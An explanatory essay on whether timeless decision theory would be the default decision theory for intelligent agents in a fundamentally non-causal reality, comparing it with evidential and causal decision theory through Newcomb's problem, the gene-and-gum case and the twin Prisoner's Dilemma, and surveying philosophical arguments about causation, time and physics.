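# Timeless decision theory as the default for intelligent agents in a non-causal reality

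## The claim and the decision theories it compares

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow from its acts. A long dispute in the field is whether a reason for an act has to be something the act would bring about. Timeless decision theory (TDT) comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, a 2010 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A TDT agent chooses as if it were settling the output of a computation that may be running in several places, not just the movement of one body at one time. It therefore gives weight to things its act does not cause, such as what an exact copy of it does in a sealed room or what somebody predicted about it last week.

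Defenders of TDT usually argue that agents who follow it get better outcomes. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum, made a stronger claim in a question thread they had opened about acausal extortion, meaning threats between parties who have no causal contact. During a side argument about which decision theory a very capable agent would hold, they wrote that if reality is "fundamentally non-causal", TDT is more than a strategy for games against other agents. It is "the default decision theory for an intelligent agent to adopt". The other commenter disagreed, and the two argued for several rounds without settling the question.

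The claim is a conditional, so someone may accept it and still think that causation is fundamental, in which case the claim would not apply to our world. Someone else may think that there is no causation in fundamental physics but deny that anything follows about timeless decision theory.

"Default" here can mean either the procedure an agent ought to use when it has no special reason to use another, or the procedure capable agents would in fact end up using, whatever they wanted and whoever built them. These can differ. Human beings mostly ended up counting in tens, though few would say they ought to have preferred ten to twelve. People ought to take base rates into account when they judge probabilities, but very often they don't. The argument in the LessWrong exchange moved between these senses. The thread's author found TDT a reasonable way for an agent to think, while the other commenter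 wanted to know why an agent would come to think that way unless somebody had designed it to.

Both senses contrast with a tactic, which is a rule that an agent adopts because others respond to its having that rule. A shopkeeper who never haggles may not object to haggling itself. He keeps the policy because customers learn of it and stop trying, and he would have no reason to keep it if they never learned of it. Many people who reject TDT as an account of rational choice would grant that it is a good tactic against agents who can predict you. The LessWrong claim is that in a non-causal world TDT would not need this justification.

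### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case for comparing the theories, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all of this.

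| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes (the lower row) pays $1,000 more in each column, which seems a conclusive reason to do it. But people who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

Everyone in the dispute agrees that an agent should weigh the value of each possible outcome by a probability. They disagree about which probability. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability of a state of the world given the act:

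V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A & S)

Here A is an act, S runs over the possible states, and U(A & S) is the value of doing A in state S. The formula measures how good a world the agent should expect on learning that it has done A. Take a predictor that is right 99% of the time whichever way the agent chooses, and count value in dollars:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

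An EDT agent therefore takes one box, because it calculates a much higher expected payoff for doing so. With these payoffs, it would make the same choice for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

Causal decision theory (CDT) starts from the complaint that evidence is the wrong thing to chase. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but the first toss does nothing to the second. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* puts the point, a good decision aims at a good outcome and not at signs of one. Robert Stalnaker proposed the remedy in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked it out in print in 1978. They replaced the conditional probability with the probability of a conditional:

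U(A) = Σ P(A > S) × U(A & S)

A > S means "if the agent were to do A, S would be true". In Newcomb's problem, the forecast is complete before the agent acts, so the opaque box has the same chance p that it would be full if the agent took one box or if the agent took both.

- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead of taking only the opaque one whatever p is, so the advice is the same whether the agent is almost certain that the opaque box is empty or full.

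In Lewis's 1981 version of causal decision theory, the agent assigns probabilities to "dependency hypotheses". Each is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. The value of an act is its average value across these hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. In Newcomb's problem there are effectively two hypotheses, that the box is full whatever the agent does and that it is empty whatever the agent does. Taking both boxes again has the higher value. Lewis built the causation into these descriptions of the world, so his formula contains no special causal kind of probability. In a world without causal facts, an agent would have nothing to put in the descriptions, or would have to put in something other than causal dependence.

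The obvious objection to CDT is that its followers end up poorer in Newcomb's problem. Causal theorists answer that the problem is a freak case, in which somebody has arranged to reward irrationality. They hold this position even when the predictor is infallible, and say that an agent who takes one box and finds the million would still have had a thousand more by taking both.

Causal theorists do concede that an agent who knows it will face the problem next month, and whom the predictor has not yet examined, has an excellent causal reason to become the kind of agent that takes one box. Its disposition will cause the forecast. If the change lasts and the predictor reads dispositions with 99% accuracy, the expected payoff is $990,000 for becoming a one-boxer and $11,000 for remaining a two-boxer, and this time the probabilities used to calculate it are causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy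 describes causal theorists who accept that it is rational to acquire this disposition but still maintain that the act it later produces, taking one box, is irrational.

This case for TDT is purely tactical. Yudkowsky generalises it by arguing that CDT and EDT agents would choose to imitate a TDT agent on a large class of problems if they could. The argument assumes ordinary causation throughout, and it gives a CDT agent a reason to imitate TDT only for predictions that nobody has made yet, since changing its mind today cannot affect a prediction made yesterday. It therefore gives little direct support to the LessWrong claim, which needs a reason for TDT that holds even when adopting it changes nobody's behaviour.

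EDT and CDT also disagree in cases without an uncannily accurate predictor. Gibbard and Harper, and later Lewis, pointed out that the Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure when the players are psychological twins. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Twins who know that they think alike can each treat their own choice as strong evidence of the other's. If they are alike enough, an EDT agent will therefore cooperate. A CDT agent will defect, because its choice cannot affect what the other player does.

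### Causal graphs and interventions

The phrase "what the act would bring about" needs a more exact definition before we can ask what it means in a non-causal world. The definition used in TDT comes from the theory of causal graphs, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop. A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. An arrow from one variable to another means the second depends directly on the first. Each variable has a rule that determines its value, or the probabilities of its possible values, from the variables whose arrows point to it.

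Yudkowsky uses a medical case with three variables: a gene, chewing gum, and a fatal throat abscess. The gene makes people more likely to chew gum and to get the abscess, but chewing gum protects against the abscess. The causal graph has arrows from the gene to both gum and abscess, and from gum to abscess.

Suppose half the population has the gene, and 90% of carriers chew gum but only 10% of non-carriers do. Among carriers, abscesses kill 80% of chewers and 90% of non-chewers. Among non-carriers, they kill 10% of chewers and 20% of non-chewers. Chewing gum lowers the risk by ten percentage points in both groups. But overall, 73% of chewers die, compared with 27% of non-chewers, because most chewers are carriers.

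Watching people chew gum is a different thing from making them chew it. The notation do(gum) stands for an intervention, in which someone sets the variable by hand. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post, gives the standard recipe. Delete the rule that normally fixes the variable, and cut the arrows that point into it. Learning its value now reveals nothing about its former causes. Leave the arrows that point out of it alone, so that its effects still follow. The two calculations differ in a single term:

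P(death | gum) = Σ P(gene | gum) × P(death | gene, gum)

P(death | do(gum)) = Σ P(gene) × P(death | gene, gum)

Each line sums over two cases, having the gene and lacking it. In the first line, learning that somebody chews gum raises the probability that they carry the gene from 50% to 90%. In the second, the probability stays at 50%, because a person who chews gum on an experimenter's orders is no more likely than anyone else to carry the gene. The risk of death is then 45% with gum and 55% without.

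A CDT agent that knows nothing about its own genes uses the second line and chews. An EDT agent with the same information, if it treats itself as one more member of the population, uses the first line and abstains. It therefore gives up real protection to avoid bad news. Most people find that absurd, yet many of them think it sensible to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The difference is surprisingly hard to explain, since in both cases the act is a sign of something it does not cause.

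Newcomb's problem also has a graph. Arrows run from the agent's disposition to the forecast and to the act, and from the forecast to the contents of the opaque box. The contents and the act together determine the payoff. To evaluate do(one box), a CDT agent cuts the arrow from disposition to act. This leaves no path from the act back to the forecast, so the chance of a full box stays at p whichever act the agent considers, and taking both boxes has the higher expected payoff.

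Yudkowsky proposed keeping the graph and moving the point of intervention. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* states the rule in one sentence: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". That output includes the output of every other instance and simulation of the computation. A good enough predictor of the agent runs the same computation, or something that stands in for it, but a gene does not. The theory therefore yields one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, the causal answer in the gum case and cooperation between twins, a combination that neither older theory yields.

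| | EDT | CDT | TDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | two boxes | one box |
| Gene and gum | abstain | chew | chew |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin | cooperate | defect | cooperate |

### Three positions on a non-causal world

TDT extends causal graphs rather than replacing them, so the LessWrong claim is less obvious than it sounds. If reality contains no causation, CDT seems to lose the facts it depends on, but TDT still uses diagrams with arrows and an intervention within them.

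One position is the claim itself, that timeless decision theory is the default in a reality without causation, because the dependence of many events on one computation is logical and does not need causation.

A second position is that causal-style choice survives. Causation might be missing from the fundamental laws but still be real at the scale of agents and experiments. Alternatively, an agent might rely on claims about what would happen if it acted, without asking whether the act causes anything. Some philosophers who accept causation have also considered separating CDT from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Hedden suggested in 2023 renaming it counterfactual decision theory, because its guiding idea is to favour options that would have good outcomes if the agent took them. J. Dimitri Gallow thinks renaming it is unnecessary.

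According to the third position, an agent in a non-causal world should use a decision theory that doesn't involve causation. EDT is the obvious candidate, since its formula uses only conditional probabilities. Even before TDT, some theorists wanted to remove causation from decision theory because nobody had defined it in terms of what can be observed. Causal theorists have responded by attacking the positivism behind this objection and by trying to clarify the concept of causation, but their response assumes that causation exists.

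## What it could mean for reality to be non-causal

"Fundamentally non-causal" could describe at least four situations. The basic laws of physics might contain no causes. Time might not exist. Reality might consist of many worlds, or many mathematical structures, with no causal contact between them. Or causes might exist but have no proper order, because they form a loop or there is no fact about which of two events comes first. An agent would have different things to reason with in each case, and some of these situations would undermine causal decision theory less than the phrase suggests.

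### Laws that contain no causes

Bertrand Russell gave the best-known argument that physics has no use for causes. He presented it to the Aristotelian Society in London on 4 November 1912, as Price notes in *Where would we be without counterfactuals?*, and published it in 1913. His target was the "law of causality", which philosophers believed all science relied on. The law, as Russell states it in *Mysticism and Logic and Other Essays*, which reprints the paper, is roughly that for any event there is a second event and a length of time such that, whenever the first happens, the second follows after that length of time.

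Some time must pass between a cause and its effect, because there are other instants between any two, so the effect cannot come at the very next instant. Something can happen during that time to prevent the effect. Russell imagines putting a penny into a ticket machine, only for an earthquake to upset the machine before the ticket comes out, so the penny does not guarantee the ticket. To get a guarantee, we would have to count the surroundings as part of the cause. But the more of them we count, the less likely it is that the same cause will ever happen again, which would make a rule about what always follows it useless.

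Russell argued that physicists in fact do something else. They write equations that relate the state of a whole system at a moment to the way it is changing at that moment. For each body in the solar system, for instance:

m × d²x/dt² = F

Here m is the body's mass, x is its position, d²x/dt² is its acceleration, and F is the gravitational force on it, which depends on where all the bodies are. Anyone who knew the position and velocity of every body at one moment could in principle work out their positions at any other moment, past or future. If we ran a film of the planets backwards, every velocity would change sign but the accelerations would stay the same, so the reversed motion would also obey the law. Russell found nothing here that could be called a cause or an effect, and wrote that there is "merely a formula".

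So the future determines the past in the same sense that the past determines the future. Russell thought we overlook this because we describe causes precisely and effects vaguely. For example, many different things can kill a man, so each cause seems to fix its effect while the effect leaves its cause open. This is because "his death" is a vague description of a small part of the world. If we instead take a dose of arsenic as the cause and the entire state of the world five minutes later as the effect, one cause has many possible effects.

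This symmetry affects how we should think about choice. Russell argues in *On the Notion of Cause, with Applications to the Free-Will Problem* that the usual belief that our wishes can change the future but not the past is true only because we define an effect as coming after its cause. Our present wishes depend on what came before them, so if they were different, the past would be different too. Philosophers now call such a statement a backtracking counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened otherwise that lets the past differ to fit the change. CDT has to exclude these claims to get its answer in Newcomb's problem, but the laws Russell describes give no reason to hold the past fixed rather than the future.

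The laws also don't single out one earlier event as the cause. To calculate exactly what will happen at some spot on Earth one second from now, we have to account for everything within about 300,000 kilometres, because nothing travels faster than light. That region includes the whole Earth and extends most of the way to the Moon. *Causal Fictionalism* (Eagle, 2023) makes this point using an event's past light cone, which is all the places and times from which something could have reached the event without outrunning light. A complete slice across the cone determines the event, but part of a slice does not. A complete slice from a century ago determines it as well as one from a second ago.

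It would be absurd to treat everything in an event's past light cone as a cause of it. *Causation in a physical world* (Field 2003) gives the example of a fire that goes out after Sara aims a water hose at it and Sam prays for it to stop. Both of them are in the fire's past light cone, and a full calculation needs the state of the place where Sam is praying as much as that of the place where Sara is standing. If we had to treat all such events alike, his prayer would be as much a cause as her hose. We would then have no reason to talk about causes, since we do so to pick out the few earlier events that made a difference.

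In *Pragmatic Causation*, Eagle (2007) follows Field in separating two arguments in Russell's case. Eagle finds the argument from two-way laws weak, because the direction of causation might come from something other than the laws, such as the steady rise of entropy (roughly, disorder) from an unusually orderly beginning. One small event might also determine another without being determined by it, even if complete states of the world determine each other.

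Eagle takes the problem of selecting a cause more seriously. Slim shoots Bruce, and Bruce dies. The shot did not guarantee the death, because Slim could have missed or Sharon could have thrown herself in the way. Eagle therefore does not require causes to guarantee their effects. It can be true that Bruce would have lived if Slim had not fired, even though Bruce would have died if Sharon had fired instead. The first statement lets us identify Slim's shot as the cause without listing everything that might have interfered. This seems right as an account of how people talk about causes, but it goes beyond the laws of physics, because something has to settle which alternatives we should consider when we imagine that Slim did not fire.

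Recent writing on physics has mostly added examples to Russell's argument. *On Causality and Predictivity* (2026) notes that the equations of electromagnetism allow more than one field around the same electric current. The current might be emitting or receiving, depending on conditions infinitely far away, so the current alone is not a cause of the field. *Causality in Physics* (2026) notes that Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism and the basic equations of quantum mechanics are all symmetrical in time to a very good approximation. Eagle notes that what physicists call the "causal structure" of relativity only rules out causal connections between events too far apart for light to link them, and does not imply that any event causes another.

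An agent in such a world can still use laws, facts about the present and correlations of every kind to make predictions and calculate the conditional probabilities that EDT uses. But the laws do not determine which facts it should hold fixed when it imagines acting differently.

### Reality without time

Some physicists and philosophers, most famously the physicist Julian Barbour, believe that time is unreal. In Barbour's picture, there are many complete arrangements of everything in the universe, like the unordered frames of a film, and no time in which one follows another.

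The absence of time seems to rule out causation. We think of a throw as causing a window to break partly because the throw comes first. Some philosophers allow causes that act at the same moment as their effects, as when a ball dents the cushion it rests on, but Tallant points out in *Causation in a Timeless world?* that simultaneity is also a relation in time. The absence of time also seems to rule out agents, since we think of an agent as something that lasts through time and brings about changes.

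In *Causation in a timeless world*, Sam Baron and Kristie Miller (2014) propose a way to evaluate counterfactuals on the supposition that there is no time, and then use it to evaluate causal claims. Their main aim is only to show that people in a timeless world could still properly assert some counterfactual and causal claims.

In a later paper, Baron and Miller argue that causation could exist without time. Their argument, as Tallant reports it, assumes that time exists only where some things are earlier than, later than or simultaneous with others. It also assumes that one event causes another, separate event if the second would not have happened without the first. Baron and Miller describe a tiny world that obeys a version of the Schrödinger equation, the central equation of quantum mechanics, with no time variable in it. Two particles in this world must have opposite spins, and the first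 is up while the second is down. The most similar worlds in which the first is not up have the same law, so in those worlds the second is not down. The second spin therefore depends on the first, which by assumption is enough for causation.

The law in this example works equally well in the other direction, so each spin would count as a cause of the other, which is an odd result if causes are meant to guide action. Tallant raises a different objection. He accepts the counterfactuals but denies that they are causal. In a spinning rod made of a red metal cylinder soldered end to end to a blue one, the blue half would turn at a different speed if the red half did, but nobody would say that the turning of one half causes the turning of the other.

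A defender of Baron and Miller could reply that Tallant's counterfactual involves backtracking, since if the two halves were turning at different speeds, it would have to be because nobody had soldered them together. A timeless world has no past to backtrack into, so the two cases would differ. Tallant responds by removing the past from his own example and imagining a world that consists of a single instant of the spinning rod. The speed of the blue half still depends on the speed of the red half, and this still does not seem to be causation. He suggests that, in general, if a feature of a whole system and the state of one part together necessitate the state of another part, they do not cause it. For example, a coin that lies heads up must have its tails side down, but the position of the heads does not cause the position of the tails.

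Yet Tallant himself tentatively accepts causation without time, for a different reason. He starts with separate instants, each a motionless arrangement of objects in space, and orders them by entropy. Entropy increases towards what we call the future, so the series has the same order that time would give it. Suppose I do something in one instant and something else in an instant further along the series. If the second action is missing from the most similar timeless worlds in which I don't do the first, then the second depends on the first, without a whole system forcing them to match. On a counterfactual theory of causation, the first would be a cause of the second.

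In an earlier version of this argument, Tallant claimed that removing the relations of earlier and later from an ordinary world would leave all its counterfactuals the same. Baron and Miller replied that if the laws also stayed the same, time would make no physical difference to anything, which they found hard to believe. If the laws changed, the counterfactuals could change with them. Tallant now claims only that some dependence would survive. He gives little support even for this, since he mostly says that he sees no obvious reason to doubt it, and he takes the counterfactual theory of causation for granted. Still, the burden of proof has shifted to those who think that a timeless world must lack causes.

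The opposite inference, from no causation to no time, fails more plainly. Russell's planets move through time and obey laws about how they move, but he found no causes among them. Time and causation can therefore come apart in both directions, if Tallant is right:

| | Causation | No causation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A throw breaks a window | Russell's planets |
| No time | Tallant's instants in order of entropy | One instant of the spinning rod |

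An agent that uses timeless decision theory can believe in ordinary time and ordinary causes, so the theory's name does not commit anyone to the bottom row. "Timeless" describes only the computation, whose result does not depend on when it is run, much as 7 × 8 has the same answer on any day.

An agent in a timeless world would have facts about how each instant is arranged, including anything that looks like a memory or a record. If Tallant's ordering works, the agent would also have a direction and some forward-looking counterfactuals, and could make roughly the calculations a CDT agent makes. Without the ordering, it would have only patterns that hold across the arrangements.

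### Separate worlds and broken causal order

Reality could also be non-causal in the sense that its parts cannot affect one another. The philosopher David Lewis, whose version of CDT the previous section described, believed that every possible world exists and that none of them can affect another. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that every mathematical structure exists and that our universe is one of them. This reading fits the original LessWrong thread well, since the thread was about acausal extortion.

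In Lewis's picture, causation within each world may still be as robust as anyone could want, so an agent that cares only about its own world can use CDT as before. The absence of causation between worlds matters only if the agent cares about what happens in other worlds, and even then it can rely on logic. Suppose someone in each of two disconnected worlds types 7 × 8 into a working calculator. Both screens show 56. No signal has passed between them, but anyone who sees one screen and knows about the other calculator can tell what it shows.

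Tegmark's proposal goes further, because it makes the agent's own world a mathematical object. The parts of such an object are related mathematically. For example, the definition of a triangle in flat space implies that its angles add up to 180 degrees, but doesn't cause them to. Even so, someone who accepts the proposal could say that causation is a pattern within some mathematical structures, including ours, so the proposal doesn't settle whether agents have causes to reason about.

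Reality could also contain causation but have a looped or undefined causal order. In a loop, one event helps cause a second, which helps cause the first, as might happen if someone could send a message into the past. In an undefined order, there is no fact about which of two events comes causally before the other. In either case, an agent could still influence things, but it could not draw an ordinary causal graph of its situation.

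### Eliminated, emergent and primitive causation

If the basic laws contain no causes, causation might still exist at another level. Philosophers disagree about this, and the LessWrong claim depends heavily on who is right.

Causal eliminativists think that our talk of cause and effect describes nothing in the world. They accept that flames regularly follow when people strike matches, and that some events make others more probable, but they deny that there is a further relation of causing. Russell wanted philosophers to give up the word "cause" altogether, although he allowed a weak everyday use of it. If windows have nearly always broken when people threw stones at them, we may call the throw the cause and expect the next window to break, as long as we don't think it has to. He accepted that night is the cause of day in this sense.

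At the other extreme, causation is primitive, meaning that we cannot explain it in terms of anything else. If this is true, the condition in the LessWrong claim is false, at least as a statement about the laws of our world. The philosopher Tim Maudlin defends a related view, in which the fundamental laws generate later states of the world from earlier ones, so the direction from past to future is built into the laws.

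Emergent causation lies between these views. It is real at the scale of agents and experiments but absent from the fundamental laws, much as soup can be hot even though a single molecule has no temperature. Russell himself described some of the conditions under which causal patterns can appear. He called a system "practically isolated" if other states of the universe could disturb it but we have reason to believe those states will not occur. One event can reliably follow another inside such a system, though Russell considered this luck that would fail if the rest of the universe were different.

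Eagle argues that this sort of isolation does not come from the laws of physics. Mosquito nets reduce malaria, and a causal model that includes this fact is a good guide to action. But the laws permit strange outside events that would let mosquitoes through the net. We can ignore these events only if we assume they are improbable, and the dynamical laws do not supply that assumption. Eagle therefore distinguishes three responses: eliminating causes, reducing them to physics, and adding something to physics. He worries that the third would conflict with the completeness of physics, so he explores the idea that causal models are useful fictions.

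Emergent causation appears to be a common view among philosophers of physics. According to *Without microphysical causation, just anything cannot begin to exist just anywhere* (2025), most philosophers no longer find Russell's eliminativism compelling, but many philosophers of physics are "neo-Russellians". They agree with Russell that causation is not physically fundamental, but they think causal relations are real and help people choose effective strategies, for example when doctors decide how to treat a patient.

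Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the opinions of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, and PhilPapers lists 892 responses to the one about causation. Only 4% accepted or leaned towards the view that causation does not exist. About 37% favoured an account in terms of counterfactuals or difference-making, 23% an account in terms of processes or production, and 21% the view that causation is primitive. Another 12% were undecided. The question did not mention fundamental physics, so the figures show that eliminativism is rare but not how many philosophers think causation is emergent.

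A neo-Russellian can accept that reality is fundamentally non-causal and still believe in causal facts about boxes, predictors and mosquito nets. Nancy Cartwright argued in 1979 that agents need such facts to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones. If these facts exist at the scale where agents act, a CDT agent can fill in its dependency hypotheses as before, and it will still take both boxes. Anyone arguing from non-causal physics to timeless decision theory would therefore have to defend eliminativism or explain why an agent should base its choices about boxes and nets on the structure of the fundamental laws.

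## How timeless decision theory reaches a choice

Yudkowsky builds timeless decision theory (TDT) from ordinary causal graphs. He adds nodes that stand for the outputs of computations, and a rule that the agent should represent its own decision as one of those nodes.

### Uncertainty about a calculation

Suppose someone sets two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, to multiply 678 by 987 and show the result at the same moment, so no signal can pass between them in time. You have checked both machines transistor by transistor and are sure they work. You haven't done the multiplication, but a reliable source has told you the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168.

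As far as you know, each screen has a 50% chance of showing 669,186 and a 50% chance of showing 669,168. An ordinary causal graph connects the two machines only through their shared past, such as the factory that made them, and you already know everything about the machines that their past could tell you. The graph therefore treats the screens as independent, which implies a 25% chance that the one in Mongolia shows 669,186 while the one at Neptune shows 669,168. Anyone who trusted the graph should pay nearly $25 for a ticket that wins $100 if the screens disagree in that way. Yudkowsky points out that you wouldn't pay ten cents for it.

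Suppose two people each roll a die and add the result to a number in a sealed envelope, and both envelopes hold the same number. Their totals will be related, but once you have seen the number in the envelope, you can learn nothing more about one total from the other. With the calculators, the results stay related even after you have inspected both machines completely, because you still lack the answer to a sum rather than a fact about either machine.

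Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the answer to 678 × 987, with an arrow to each screen. Nobody can observe this node directly, but you can learn its value by reading one of the screens or multiplying on paper, and then you know what both screens will show. The node represents your ignorance of the answer, which follows the same rules as ignorance about a common cause. He does not think that the number physically affects the electronics. An agent that instantly knew every consequence of its beliefs would not need such nodes.

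The method assumes that a computation has the same output wherever it runs. Yudkowsky calls "multiply by 987" an algorithm, since its output depends on the number you put in. It becomes a computation once the input is fixed, for example at 678.

### The procedure

If a mind works by computing, its decision is also the output of a computation, and the mind does not know that output until it has finished deciding. A TDT agent therefore treats its own choice much as you treated the product of 678 and 987. The procedure has six steps:

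1. Draw a causal graph of the situation, including the agent's own act and whatever influences it.
2. Add a logical node for the output of the computation that the agent is now using to decide.
3. Draw an arrow from this node to every physical system that runs the computation or accurately models it. The agent's own body is one of them.
4. Set the node to one possible output, leave the rest of the graph alone, and work out how probable each outcome would be.
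5. Weight the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Do the same for every other possible output.
6. Return the output with the highest total.

In the notation used earlier for EDT and CDT, with C for the logical node, the total for an output A is:

T(A) = Σ P(S | C = A) × U(A & S)

TDT's formula resembles EDT's because no arrows lead into the logical node in Yudkowsky's graphs. With no arrows to cut, setting the node gives the same probabilities as learning its value. But an EDT agent asks what it would learn from its act, which may have causes such as a gene, while a TDT agent asks what would follow from the output of its computation, which has no causes.

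Yudkowsky gives only this core of the theory. He postpones the full formal statement because he wants to add steps related to Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability (roughly, that a choice should still look best to an agent who is certain of making it), but the paper ends without them.

A deterministic computation has only one output, so every other output the agent considers is logically impossible. Yudkowsky accepts this. An agent can still reason about an output it will never produce, as long as it doesn't yet know that it won't. Similarly, before anyone proved Fermat's last theorem, mathematicians could reason sensibly about what would follow if it were false, although it could not have been.

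### Newcomb's problem with a copied mind

Most versions of Newcomb's problem do not explain how the predictor works, but Yudkowsky supplies a mechanism. In his version, Andy is a mind running on a computer, so he can be copied exactly. At 7 a.m. the experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings and run the copy through the whole problem, including a recording which announces that the opaque box is already full or empty. They put the million dollars in the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. At 8 a.m. the original Andy hears the same recording, which is now true, and chooses.

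| Variable | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Output of Andy's computation | nothing else in the graph |
| Andy's state at 7 a.m. | nothing else in the graph |
| The copy's choice | Andy's state at 7 a.m., output of the computation |
| Contents of the opaque box | the copy's choice |
| Andy's choice at 8 a.m. | Andy's state at 7 a.m., output of the computation |
| Andy's payoff | contents of the box, Andy's choice at 8 a.m. |

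Suppose Andy is a TDT agent. If he sets the logical node to "one box", the copy takes one box, the experimenters fill the opaque box, and Andy collects $1,000,000. If he sets it to "two boxes", the copy takes both, the opaque box stays empty, and Andy collects $1,000. His computation therefore returns "one box", as does the copy's.

A CDT agent in Andy's place intervenes further down, on the choice at 8 a.m., and so takes both boxes.

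Yudkowsky objects that this agent treats itself as an exception. A causal decision theorist who watches a thousand of these games correctly expects that when a player takes only one box, it will contain a million dollars. But when his own turn comes, he switches to a different graph, in which the player's choice has nothing to do with the contents of the box.

A causal theorist could reply that every intervention alters the graph, and that nobody expects the altered graph to describe cases where no one intervened. Bob's use of a second graph is therefore not an error in itself.

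Yudkowsky's more specific complaint is that Bob relies on an outcome he could recognise as impossible. Bob imagines taking one box and finding it empty, though that would require the same computation to give different answers in Bob and his copy. The TDT agent also considers impossible outcomes, but only ones it cannot yet identify as impossible. This difference counts against CDT only if a rational agent must respect the logical link between the two runs when it imagines acting differently, and a committed causal theorist will deny that.

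### When the predictor may be running something else

Exact copying simplifies the example, but the predictor doesn't need it. The young Gauss found that the numbers from 1 to 100 total 5,050 without adding them one by one, and a predictor might likewise find a shortcut to Andy's answer. It could ignore the colour of the walls, for example, since that is unlikely to change Andy's choice. If the shortcut provably gives the same output as Andy's reasoning, Yudkowsky uses one logical node to represent both.

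A good shortcut may still be fallible. The Rabin–Miller test, for instance, checks whether a large number is prime without searching for its factors, and a number that is not prime has less than a one in a million chance of passing ten rounds. For a fallible predictor, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the logical node to the prediction and attaches a probability to it. He directs the arrow this way because a change in Andy's computation would change the prediction, while a change in the prediction would leave Andy's choice as it was. If the predictor is right 90% of the time whichever way Andy chooses, the totals are:

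- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
- Two boxes: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

Andy might also be unsure whether the predictor's method has anything to do with his computation. Yudkowsky handles this with a further variable that works like a switch. In one position, the logical node determines the prediction. In the other, it doesn't. Let q be the probability that it does, and let r be the chance that the box is full if it doesn't:

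- One box: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × r × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × (r × $1,000,000 + $1,000)

The terms with r cancel when we compare the two lines. Taking one box is better by q × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so a TDT agent takes one box whenever q is above 0.1%. If q is zero, it takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would.

Yudkowsky admits that his treatment of fallible predictors is somewhat ad hoc. He thinks the underlying problem is that these networks were designed for physical mechanisms and are poorly suited to relations between mathematical statements. The calculation is simple given q, but the theory has no method for finding q.

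### The Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy

Yudkowsky's 2010 paper announces that TDT agents can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but it never works through the payoffs. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, do this for two players who reason in exactly the same way and choose in separate rooms. The table gives one player's payoff:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
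|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These amounts are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but they depend on the twin's move instead of the forecast. Two CDT agents both defect and get $1,000 each.

A TDT agent draws arrows from its logical node to both players. If it sets the node to "cooperate", both cooperate and receive $1,000,000 each, whereas "defect" gives them $1,000 each. The agent excludes the other two cells of the table because they would require one computation to have two outputs. Both agents therefore cooperate, although neither cares what the other receives.

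The stakes in this example are so lopsided that even a small chance of facing a copy would be enough. Suppose instead that mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Let q be the probability that the other player runs the same computation, and suppose that otherwise the other player cooperates with a fixed probability r:

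- Cooperate: q × 2 + (1 − q) × 2r
- Defect: q × 1 + (1 − q) × (1 + 2r)

Cooperating is better by 2q − 1, where q is the probability the agent assigns to the other player running the same computation, so a TDT agent cooperates only if q is greater than 1/2. It has no general preference for cooperation and defects against a stranger whose choice has no connection with its own.

Yudkowsky presents this result as a formal version of what the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. Hofstadter argued that players who know they are all equally rational should expect to reach the same answer, and should therefore choose the one that is best if everyone gives it.

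### Chewing gum

In the gum case, TDT has to ignore what the act is a sign of. Yudkowsky's own death rates from throat abscesses are:

| | Chews gum | Does not chew |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

Gum saves ten people in a hundred among carriers of the gene and three in a hundred among everyone else. Suppose again that half the population carries the gene, and that carriers make up 90% of the people who chew but only 10% of those who don't. An EDT agent then calculates its risk of death like this:

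- Chew: 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9%
- Abstain: 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 19.8%

It abstains. In the simplest TDT graph, the logical node has an arrow to the agent's own chewing and none to the gene, since a gene neither runs the agent's computation nor models it. The chance of having the gene therefore stays at 50% for both outputs:

- Chew: 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8% = 48.5%
- Abstain: 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%

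The TDT agent chews, whatever share of the population has the gene, because chewing lowers the risk in both rows of the table.

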